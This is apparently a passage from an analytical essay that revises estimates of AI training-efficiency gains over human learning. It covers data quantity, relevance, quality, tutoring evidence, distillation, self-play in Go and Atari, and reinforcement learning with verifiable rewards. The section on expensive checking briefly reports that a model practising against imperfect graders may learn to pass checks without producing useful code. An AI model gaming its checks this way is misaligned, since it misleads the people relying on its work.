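Models can keep learning from far more data than the optimal amount, but this overtraining lowers training efficiency. By the refitted constants, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens uses about five times the minimum computation needed to reach the same loss. An estimator should therefore not count very high ratios of tokens to parameters as a further gain.

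A developer can gain from correcting undertraining only if it can find the extra data. For a training run of 1e24 FLOP, equal to a human lifetime, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires about 1.8 trillion tokens. Gemma 2-9B was trained on more than four times that amount, so there is enough text for a run of this size. For the 1e28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA, the same ratio requires about 180 trillion tokens.

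At the larger scale, the supply of text grows much more slowly than demand. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year while the computation used to train language models grows fourfold. To keep the best ratio of data to model size as computation quadruples, a developer would have to double the data every year. After five years the developer would need 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16 per cent. A fivefold improvement in data efficiency from repetition and averaging would cover a little over two years of growth in demand.

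The amount of text is also a poor guide to how much useful data exists. Much of what makes someone a good researcher comes from choosing experiments, seeing them fail and trying again, and little of this appears on the web. Collecting 1.8 trillion data points of such experience at one per second would take about 58,000 years, although many copies of an AI could collect them in parallel. Davidson and Houlden list how much can be learned from an hour of data as a separate factor. Undertraining also overlaps with the factor for relevance, because a brain that spends most of its life on irrelevant material has even less useful data than the calculation assumes.

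### Short lives as a biological limit

Davidson and Houlden argue, without relying on the Chinchilla formula, that the brain is probably undertrained because animals don't live long enough to keep learning for thousands of years. Natural selection could add synapses much more easily than it could add centuries of life. So even if extra experience would have helped more than extra synapses, brains would have ended up larger and less trained than a designer with unlimited training time would choose.

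This is a good reason to expect some gain, but it doesn't determine the size. The general form of the scaling law can be used to work out how large the data shortage would have to be for a given gain. Suppose that a and b are both 0.34, and that the best ratio of data to parameters for a brain-like learner is unknown. A learner with a tenth of the ideal data per parameter then wastes only about a third of its computation, so correcting the shortage gives a gain of 1.5X. The gain is about 5X for a hundredfold shortage, 30X for a thousandfold shortage and 200X for a ten-thousandfold shortage. Davidson and Houlden's low value of 10X requires a shortage of about 250 times. Short lives make a shortage likely, but it could be only tenfold or fiftyfold, so the low end of the range should be close to 1X.

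The high value of 100,000X requires that a brain take in only about one token's worth of data per second, and that a formula equating a brain with a small version of GPT-2 nonetheless be accurate. These assumptions are hard to defend together. The value is also a downward gain, whereas Davidson and Houlden's total should use the upward gain. Even at one data point per second, the upward gain is only about 2.7 OOMs, because a brain would need to learn for about 500 lifetimes to match the best model that could be trained with one lifetime's computation.

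A range of about 1 to 1,000X, or 0 to 3 OOMs, fits this evidence better than 10 to 100,000X. The new upper end is roughly the upward gain at one data point per second, or the downward gain at ten data points per second. A larger gain remains possible, because the experiments with scarce data suggest that the formula underestimates how badly large learners do when data is scarce. Supporting a higher figure would require measuring how performance changes with size and experience in a learner that resembles a brain, which nobody has done.

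## Better selected and better taught material

Relevance and quality, two more factors on Davidson and Houlden's list, concern what a learner's data contains, while undertraining concerns how much of it there is. Relevance (3 to 10X) covers the time an expert spends on things unrelated to the job. Quality (3 to 300X) covers how much more an hour of relevant study could teach if someone chose and presented the material better.

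### How much of a life is relevant

Davidson and Houlden start from a machine learning expert who does at most eight hours of focused study a day. Their low value is 3X because an AI could study for 24 hours a day. The estimate should exclude gains in speed, and the longer study day counts as a gain in efficiency only because the baseline of 1e24 FLOP includes everything the brain computes day and night. If the other 16 hours teach the expert nothing useful, a learner that skipped them would need a third of the computation.

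Thirty years contain about 263,000 hours. A researcher who works on the subject for 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, from age 18 to 30 spends about 23,000 hours on it, or one hour in 11. Starting at 22 reduces this to about 15,000 hours, or one in 17. If only these hours mattered, even 10X would be too low.

But the rest of a researcher's life also contributes something to their research. Before the age of 18, the researcher learns to speak, read and calculate, and learns roughly how objects and people behave. A newborn shown only machine-learning papers would learn nothing from them. Later experience outside work also helps a researcher judge which claims to trust and which problems deserve attention. Even sleep, which takes up a third of the day, probably helps people retain what they have learned.

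AI developers also need a lot of material from outside the subject. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a company training an AI for AI research would use examples of the research itself, along with mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, because skills in those fields carry over well. It would also train general abilities such as problem solving, using a computer and staying coherent over long tasks. The article adds that developers have plenty of data about coding but much less that demonstrates good research taste, so they could not easily fill a whole training run with directly relevant examples.

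A simple formula shows how much the value of the other hours matters:

saving = 1 / (f + w(1 − f))

Here f is the share of hours the expert spends on the subject, and w is how much an average hour on anything else adds to the expert's skill, relative to an hour on the subject.

| Value of an hour spent on anything else (w) | Saving if a third of all hours are on the subject | Saving if a tenth are |
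|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3X | 10X |
| 0.1 | 2.5X | 5.3X |
| 0.25 | 2X | 3.1X |
| 0.5 | 1.5X | 1.8X |

Davidson and Houlden's range matches the top row, where time not spent studying is worth nothing. If an hour of ordinary life is worth a tenth as much as an hour of study, the high end of the range falls by almost half. The formula also overstates the saving, because it assumes that the 200,000th hour spent on machine learning would teach as much as the first.

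An AI trained only on relevant material would also know less than the person it is compared with. That is acceptable if the estimate is for an AI that only does research. But if the AI has to match everything an educated adult can do, far less of the adult's experience can be left out as irrelevant.

### Trials of tutoring

No trial follows people from birth to expertise on ideal material. The nearest evidence comes from tutoring, in which a teacher chooses material for one student and corrects their mistakes. Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of one SD moves an average student from the 50th to the 84th percentile of the class.

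In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that tutoring raises achievement by two SD, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. Paul von Hippel re-examined the claim in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). Almost all of Bloom's evidence came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils to ordinary lessons, to the same lessons with extra tests and feedback ("mastery learning"), or to tutoring. Fourth and fifth graders studied probability, and eighth graders studied map-making. After three weeks, the tutored pupils scored about two SD higher than those in ordinary lessons.

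Tutoring was only part of the reason. Tutored pupils who scored below 80 or 90 per cent on a quiz got corrections and took a second quiz. In Burke's study, this added about an hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning pupils, who had extra tests and feedback but no tutor, scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes, which leaves about 0.9 SD for tutoring itself. The final tests also covered only the unfamiliar topic the pupils had just studied, which makes a large effect easier to produce. A 1982 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers, but only 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests.

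Later studies found smaller effects than Bloom did. A 2020 meta-analysis of 96 randomised studies found an average effect of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies reached two SD. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found that effects were only a third to a half as large in the trials that most resembled large US programmes meant to raise standardised test scores. In the 2023–24 school year, researchers from the University of Chicago and the research organisation MDRC studied tutoring for more than 17,000 students in eight large school districts. They found gains of 0.06 to 0.09 SD, according to THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025).

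Large programmes can have irregular attendance and tutors who have to help several children at once. These problems don't affect an AI in training, so small, well-run trials are a better guide to what good material can do.

AI tutors now achieve effects of a similar size. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Between two tests, each student spent an hour with a language model, a human tutor or videos unrelated to the exam. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points (roughly 0.4 SD) more than those who watched the videos. They improved by about half a point less than students with a human tutor, and the researchers considered the two equivalent. An earlier trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and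 Eedi, 2025), found that 165 British pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human tutors, although human tutors checked every message the AI wrote.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) measured learning over whole terms. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 SD in a comparison of classes and 0.32 SD in a comparison of students. Plausible values for the effect range from almost zero to more than half an SD.

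### From standard deviations to learning speed

These effects can't be compared directly with a factor of 300, because an effect in SD is not a multiple of learning speed. It compares a student with other students, while the quality factor compares what a learner gains with the computation needed to gain it. The same SD effect can therefore represent very different amounts of learning. If all the students in a class knew almost the same amount, a small gain could move one of them up by a whole SD. Education Next puts two SD at a little over a year's progress for young children but about five years' progress in middle and high school.

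To convert an effect into a multiple, we need to know how much the untreated students learned in the same time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured both the effect and this baseline. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not. Both groups spent about the same time on the task.

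Students who had been allowed to use AI during a study session scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. The session had raised the other students' scores by 1.02 SD, so the group with AI gained 1.30 SD in the same time, or about 1.27 times as much. If scores rise in proportion to study time, access to AI made learning about 1.27 times as fast. But each extra minute probably teaches less than the one before. If the gain rises with the square root of study time, students without AI would have needed 1.27 squared, or about 1.6, times as long to gain as much.

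The answer also depends on whether we count all the students who could use AI or only those who did. About 70 per cent used it, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that they gained 0.41 SD. This converts to 1.4X if scores rise in proportion to time, or about 2X if they rise with the square root of time. But some students broke the rules during the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the original 0.28 SD. A week later the advantage had shrunk to 0.21 SD. Students who had mostly let the AI write their essays seemed to lose their advantage altogether, though there were few of them.

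The test could not have detected a very large factor. Students without AI went from 31 per cent correct before the session to 56 per cent after it, so even a perfect score would have meant a gain only 2.7 times as large. The trial supports a gain of about 1.2X to 2X from today's AI tools, but it can't show how much ideal teaching would add.

Another conversion comes from Saga Education, an American programme that gives pairs of high-school students 45 minutes a day with a trained tutor. Its students gained an extra 0.16 to 0.37 SD in mathematics, which means they made two to three times their normal progress for the year. Some of this may come from more time on mathematics, so the gain per hour is probably smaller. Davidson and Houlden treat 3X as the least that better material could achieve, but it is at the upper end of what these trials show.

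### Better data for language models

Developers improve training data by filtering out poor text, deleting duplicates and adjusting the mix of web pages, code, mathematics and other sources. They also use language models to rewrite existing text or produce new examples, known as synthetic data.

Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better data may explain most of the recent progress in AI software. At the newsletter's best guess of 10X a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable Chinese language model. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain, but developers have also replaced barely edited web pages with heavily processed text aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

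This argument is indirect. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very rapid progress, so better data can't easily explain all of it. Epoch AI researchers also tried to divide the progress between better use of data and better use of parameters. They attributed most of it to better use of data, but the margins of error were wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

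A saving for language models also doesn't directly translate into a gain over human learning. Removing spam and duplicates from web pages, for example, fixes problems that textbooks don't have. Such savings mostly help AI catch up with human learners, so they belong in the first step of Davidson and Houlden's estimate. The quality factor should include only gains from material that is better than what a good student already uses.

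Suppose a model learns as much from each token of better text as from q ordinary tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, D tokens of the better text then count as qD. The developer can reach the same loss with the same model and 1/q as many tokens, so the computation falls by a factor of q. With the original amount of computation, the developer gets the result that ordinary text would have given with q times as much. The upward and downward gains are therefore equal, as long as the only effect of better text is to replace a larger amount of ordinary text. A gain of 300X would require the model to learn as much from every token as from 300 ordinary ones.

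Such a gain lasts only until the good text runs out. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens, and a model learns four times as much per token from the best tenth as from the average. If the developer follows Chinchilla's ratio and counts each good token as four ordinary ones, training only on the best tenth gives a 4X gain up to about 1.2e26 FLOP, when the run has used all 10 trillion good tokens. A run of 1e28 FLOP would need about 90 trillion good tokens.

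The developer then has to repeat the good text, which helps less each time, or add worse text, which lowers the average quality. In this example, the good tenth is worth 40 trillion ordinary tokens, and the text the filter removed is worth another 60 trillion. For a large enough run, a strict filter would remove more value than it kept. A filter that saves a lot of computation in a small experiment may therefore save much less, or do harm, at the scale assumed for ASARA.

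### Distillation from a stronger model

Ordinary text shows a student model only which word the writer used. In distillation, the teacher model's output can also show the probability the teacher assigned to every alternative, so the student gets more information from each example.

The saving of about 33X for DistilBERT, the small model distilled from BERT, excludes the computation used to train BERT, its teacher. Training both models takes 103 per cent of BERT's computation, so a developer who wanted only one model would save nothing. If ten such students shared one teacher, each student's share of the total would be 13 per cent of BERT's computation, a saving of 7.7X. The saving per student approaches 33X only when the number of students is very large.

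A forecast of a software explosion has to count the computation used to train and run the teacher, because the company has a fixed number of chips and must use some of them for this. The same applies to the larger model when it writes synthetic data for a smaller one. A comparison between two learners can leave out the teacher's computation if it does so for both.

### Putting the material in a better order

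Curriculum learning changes the order of the material, usually by presenting easy examples before harder ones. To separate its effect from that of choosing better examples, researchers need to compare the result with the same model trained on the same examples in random order, using the same amount of computation. If a curriculum also repeats easy examples more often or drops some hard ones, any improvement may come from the selection of examples rather than their order.

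Putting training material in a better order can save only the computation that a learner would otherwise spend on material it isn't ready for. If that is a share s of the total, the efficiency gain is at most 1/(1 − s). The limit is about 1.1X if a tenth of the computation is wasted, and 2X if half is. A model trained on shuffled material also gets more chances to learn difficult topics later in training, while a pupil who misses a lesson may not. The bound would be too low if a good order also changed what the model could eventually learn, but claiming that would require a controlled comparison.

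Anania and Burke's experiments give a rough idea of what ordering adds for people, because at the end of each unit their mastery-learning pupils got corrections on what they had missed. These pupils gained about 1.1 SD. Meta-analyses of testing and feedback, which also used narrow tests, found effects of 0.73 to 0.96 SD that ordering isn't needed to explain. That leaves at most about 0.4 SD for ordering and everything else that differed, including extra teaching time. This is too little to justify a separate factor, so the default for ordering should be 1X.

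### Going beyond the best human material

Davidson and Houlden's case for 300X relies partly on AI creating demonstrations of significantly superhuman performance. No such demonstrations exist at the start of an intelligence explosion. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can get from human experts or their existing work. Filtering out all the data below this ceiling would not produce any above it.

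Developers are getting close to this ceiling in some fields. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from, and data suppliers such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to qualified specialists. Going further takes scarce computation, because an AI has to think for a long time about a problem, write a better solution than any in its training data, and pass the result on to the next model.

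The computation needed to make the material limits the total saving. Suppose perfect material would cut the computation needed for training by 300X, but producing it takes a tenth as much computation as the original training run. The saving is then 1/(1/300 + 1/10), or 9.7X, and it can't exceed 10X however good the material is. If ten models use the same material, the saving for each rises to 75X. Material that many models can share is therefore much more valuable than material made for one model, but it becomes outdated when those models advance.

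New subjects pose a further problem because little has been written about them. Today's models learned about the transformer from the original paper and from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, it will have to write a similar body of material from scratch. Forethought notes that models often learn less effectively from synthetic data than from human writing, and that a mixture of the two often works better than synthetic data alone.

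Forethought still expects these problems only to slow an explosion, and the article's author would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so an AI can set itself tasks harder than any it has already solved. Progress in many fields has also shown no clear sign of slowing as it approached the human ceiling, which suggests that passing it may not be very hard. This supports the view that data quality can keep improving beyond the human level, but it can't be used to estimate how far.

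### Ranges for relevance and quality

For relevance, a range of 1.5 to 5X fits the evidence better than 3 to 10X. The low end assumes that an hour of ordinary experience is worth about half as much to a researcher as an hour of focused study. The high end assumes that a researcher spends only a tenth of life on the subject and that the rest is worth about a tenth as much per hour. These weights for ordinary experience are judgements, because nobody has measured how much of a researcher's ability comes from it. Reaching 10X would require almost all ordinary experience to be useless.

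For quality, a reasonable range is 1.5 to 30X. The low value is in the middle of the conversions from Contractor and Reyes's trial, which tested only ordinary chatbots. The high value is close to DistilBERT's saving before counting the teacher. It is generous because distillation gives only a downward gain. Using it also means assuming that a gain from teaching one small language model could apply to a learner as efficient as a person.

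Cutting the experience an expert needs by 300X would mean learning a profession in about two weeks of full-time study. If a tenth of a 30-year life is relevant, an expert has had about 26,000 hours of useful experience. Dividing by 300 leaves 88 hours. At 250 words a minute, a typical reading speed for students, that is enough to read about 1.3 million words, or 13 fairly long books. Those books would have to contain everything the expert learned from courses, colleagues and failed experiments, in a form the learner could absorb in one reading. A 30X cut would allow about 880 hours, or five months of full-time study.

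Applying 300X above the level of human experts would mean that 26,000 hours of study taught as much as 300 experts' worth of ordinary experience. Selecting from existing human work couldn't achieve this if human experts never reach that level themselves. Developers would need a large supply of superhuman demonstrations, a learner able to understand them, and a way to produce them that uses far less computation than they save.

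## Practice that the AI generates for itself

Developers can let an AI practise to get better examples than any human can provide. The AI attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and learns from the results. Davidson and Houlden's table has no row for practice. Practice adds to a learner's experience, which the undertraining factor covers, and it can produce superhuman examples, which they count under data quality. The estimate should include the gain from practice, but adding an eighth row for it would count the gain twice unless the values in the other two rows were reduced.

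### Self-play in Go

Reinforcement learning trains a program to take actions that earn more reward. In self-play, the program plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, starting from random moves and the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

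1. For the current position, a neural network outputs a probability for every move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v).
2. A search looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time, it follows promising moves to a position it hasn't yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. The moves that the search visits most often get the highest probabilities in a new list (π), which is usually better than p.
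3. The program chooses its move from π and plays on until someone wins. Each position then gets a result (z), which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters (θ) to reduce a loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner, −π · log p penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and c‖θ‖² discourages large parameter values. After enough training, the network can predict in one pass much of what the search found with 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from those better predictions, so it finds even better moves.

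DeepMind's AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours and 24 million games of shogi in 12 hours. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

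For comparison, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life when he faced an earlier version of AlphaGo.

| Training run for Go | Games | Time | Multiple of Lee's 50,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | About 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 580 |
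| AlphaZero | 21 million | 34 hours | 420 |

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many games as AlphaZero did.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. This shows that skill at Go can far exceed the best human level. But AlphaGo Zero had about 100 times as much experience as Lee, so its result provides no evidence that machines learn more from each game than humans do.

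DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. This network always predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, and it reached moderate skill sooner. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours and reached a higher level.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from searching through possible moves during the game. With search, the larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185 (a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games). Its network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Comparisons between the program and a person should therefore separate what it learned in training from what it computes during a game.

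### The computation behind self-play

The number of games is a poor measure of training efficiency because AlphaZero spent only 0.2 seconds on each move. AlphaZero played its training games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs. Each could do at most 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total of 4.6e17. After 8 hours, or at most about 1.3e22 operations, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. If Lee's games took an hour each and his brain performed 1e15 FLOP per second, he used about 1.8e23 FLOP to play them. By this rough calculation, AlphaZero would have reached a higher level than Lee with about a fourteenth of the computation.

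This comparison favours AlphaZero in several ways. An 8-bit operation is simpler than a FLOP, and Lee's brain was also doing everything else a brain does, while AlphaZero's network only played Go. Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance* gives 13 days of training for Go instead of 34 hours. If the time needed to overtake AlphaGo rose in proportion, the advantage would shrink to about 1.5X. Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute could also make the result 100 times higher or lower.

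Almost 99 per cent of AlphaZero's chips were generating self-play games, so the games account for most of its compute. An estimate that left out this compute would greatly overstate the efficiency of self-play. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows each move and who has won.

### Learning Atari games from two hours of play

The Atari 100k test measures sample efficiency directly. A program gets 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 video games. Its score is (A − R)/(H − R), where A is the program's result, R is the result of random play and H is the average for human players. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the human players got the same limited time to learn each game.

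Ye and colleagues' program, EfficientZero, was the first to beat the human average with so little play. Its mean score was 194 per cent and its median 109 per cent. The earlier program DQN had a mean of 220 per cent and a median of 96 per cent, but it needed 500 times as much data. DQN's 200 million frames correspond to 38.5 days of play, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). Some other programs used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed.

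EfficientZero learns a model of each game and uses it to search ahead, as AlphaGo Zero did with the rules of Go. Its predecessor, MuZero, trained its model only on rewards, estimates of future reward and the results of its searches. These give too little information when data is scarce, so EfficientZero also learns to predict its own internal description of the next screen. Each step then provides at least a few hundred numbers to learn from instead of a single reward.

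EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps rather than the exact moment when each reward arrives. In the tennis game Pong, for instance, a motionless player will clearly miss the ball, but the exact frame is hard to predict. Finally, EfficientZero uses its current model to correct the value estimates attached to old experience, which a weaker version of itself generated.

Later programs still do not consistently learn as well as people. *DyMoDreamer* reports a mean of 157 per cent but a median of only 71 per cent. A few very high scores raise the mean, while the program does worse than people in at least half the games. In Freeway, a player earns a reward only after crossing an entire road. Random play almost never achieves this, and a program that never gets across has no reward to learn from, however many times it tries. Four of the six programs in the comparison scored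 zero.

Better sample efficiency can also require a lot of computation. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF, a strong Atari-playing program, and averaged their estimates. This raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 of the human level (using the average of the middle half of results) but took about 8 times as much computation. Enlarging a single network to the same size took 14 times as much and lowered the score to 0.72. BBF already trains heavily on its data, making eight updates for every step of play at its best setting, while DQN makes one update for every four steps.

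Still, the total computation can be small. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reached 110 per cent of the human score after about 3.5 hours of training per game on a machine with Nvidia 4090 graphics cards. One such card can do at most about 8e13 FLOP per second, or 1e18 FLOP in that time. A brain at 1e15 FLOP per second does 7e18 FLOP in two hours of play. The program used about 7X less computation than the brain if it ran on one card, and about the same amount if it ran on seven. This calculation leaves out the human players' years of experience with moving objects, but it also counts the whole brain, and playing Atari needs only part of it.

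### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Language models can practise in a similar way on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with automatic tests. Training repeats three steps:

- **Sampling.** The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
- **Checking.** A program gives each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
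- **Updating.** Training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and the tokens in worse-than-average attempts less likely.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failed one is 0.25 below. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing. When a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail about 85 per cent of the time.

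DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the method widely known in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went from text prediction to this kind of practice without studying worked solutions in between. According to DeepSeek's later paper in *Nature*, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Training R1-Zero took about 4 per cent as many chip-hours as training its base model.

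That was a large gain for little extra computation, but part of it came from R1-Zero writing more reasoning before it answered. This reasoning grew longer as training went on, so each problem also took more computation to solve. The 4 per cent also excludes the far larger run in which the base model learned language and mathematics.

### New abilities or better odds

R1-Zero may have learned new ways to solve problems or become more likely to use ways it already had. Researchers test which of these happened with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts, its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92 per cent.

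*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made solutions the original model could already produce more likely, and sometimes made the model lose rarer ones. Distillation from a stronger model did add solutions that the original model lacked.

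Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), they counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on some mathematics tests even with many attempts.

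Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that most training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The model improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest, and it learned to solve some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt.

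AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that practice can create new abilities. It started with random moves, and no practical number of random games would include one at champion level. But self-play always gave it an opponent it could beat about half the time, so it could improve in small steps. A language model practicing on a fixed set of problems doesn't get this gradual increase in difficulty, which would help it with problems it almost never solves. Together, the 2025 results suggest that short training runs mainly improve the odds of success, while longer runs on varied problems can add some new skills.

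Raising a model's chance of success per attempt from 1 to 50 per cent still saves computation when the model is in use, because it cuts the average number of attempts per solution from 100 to 2. This 50-fold saving is a gain in running efficiency, so estimates of learning efficiency should not include it.

The benefits also shrink as training continues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows, rising quickly in the middle and then levelling off. Some changes to the method raised the level at which the curve flattened, but many others only reached the same level sooner. A method that needs a tenth as much computation to get halfway up the curve may therefore perform no better by the end of training.

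### How much a pass or fail can teach

A pass-or-fail result contains little information, and a long attempt takes a lot of computation. A model with N parameters uses about 6N FLOP to learn from one token of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94 at the end of training, or 2.8 bits per token, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

In reinforcement learning, the model uses about 2N FLOP to write each token and another 6N to learn from it, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 80,000N FLOP. Learning whether the attempt succeeded provides at most one bit of information, and only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.08 bits because failure is almost certain.

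| Length of attempt | Text's advantage in bits per FLOP, if half of attempts succeed | If 1 per cent succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3,700X | 46,000X |
| 10,000 tokens | 37,000X | 460,000X |
| 100,000 tokens | 370,000X | 4.6 millionX |

These figures overstate the advantage of text, because no model could learn most of the 2.8 bits. Counting only the reducible loss, about 0.36 bits per token, makes every figure in the table about 8 times smaller. Text prediction still provides hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much information per FLOP.

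But a bit of reward can be much more useful than a bit of text. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so it received at most 5.3 million bits of reward, and that was enough to raise its AIME score about fivefold. This is less than a megabyte of information. Much of the information in text concerns names, phrasing and other details that don't help solve equations, while rewards show which of the model's own methods work. Choosing between methods the model already has can take little information, but learning a large body of new knowledge takes far more.

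AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by learning from its search as well as from the result. For each position, the search provided target probabilities for 362 possible moves, and the result added only who won. The targets were reliable because the search could simulate each move's consequences exactly. Language models can get richer feedback from error messages or from another model's comments on each step, but producing this feedback also takes computation, and the comments may be wrong.

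### Where checking is expensive

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies can't generate useful practice for most tasks inside a data centre. Text about business negotiations, for example, mostly describes them or gives advice, and learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. If a company has no records of people doing a task, better sample efficiency can't help. A simulation can't replace those records either if success depends on what customers or voters will want, which nobody knows until they choose.

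Reed also doubts that automatic checks are good enough even for programming. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model that practises against such a grader may get better at passing its checks without writing more useful code. Practice tasks are also slow to build. Reed reports that at Mechanize, a company that sells them, one engineer spends about a week on each.

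Reed admits that the argument is partly a guess. The argument is strongest for politics and business, where results depend on other people. AI research is easier to practise because a researcher can train a model and measure whether a new method lowers its loss.

However, these measurements use the same chips as everything else. A model with 1e11 parameters needs about 8e15 FLOP to write and learn from a 10,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, and checking the answer takes almost no compute. If testing a research idea takes even a small training run of 1e21 FLOP, each result takes about 125,000 times as much compute. Getting as many results as R1-Zero did would then take 5.3e27 FLOP, more than half of the 1e28 that Davidson and Houlden assume for training ASARA. If each experiment took 1e24 FLOP, the same number of results would take about 500 times as much compute as that training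 run.

Forethought accepts that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and that each new generation of AI could take months to train. It argues that better algorithms would gradually reduce the compute needed for both, as they have in the past. Experiments that need less compute allow more practice with the same chips, but this gain comes from the better algorithms, whose effect is already counted elsewhere in the estimate. A company can also run smaller experiments, but the results may not hold for larger models.

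### A multiplier for practice

Self-generated practice should get 1X as a separate factor. People also practise and check their answers, so an AI's practice is a gain over human learning only if it is better or more plentiful than theirs. The range for undertraining (1 to 1,000X) already allows for more practice, and the range for data quality (1.5 to 30X) already allows for better practice.

Within those ranges, the evidence supports a gain of roughly 1 to 10X where checks are exact and take little computation. The Go and Atari calculations gave advantages of about 1.5 to 14X and 1 to 7X. Both rely on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computation, and both compare the whole brain with a program that plays one game. Applying 10X to AI research would require checks almost as efficient and reliable as applying the rules of Go. Where every check needs its own training run, 1X is the safer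 assumption, and practice could even be less efficient than studying existing work.

Self-play took Go programs past the human level. Forecasters can cite this as evidence that human skill is not the limit, but they can't express the programs' advantage as orders of magnitude of training efficiency if people could never catch up by training for longer.

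## Biological and evolutionary limits on how brains learn

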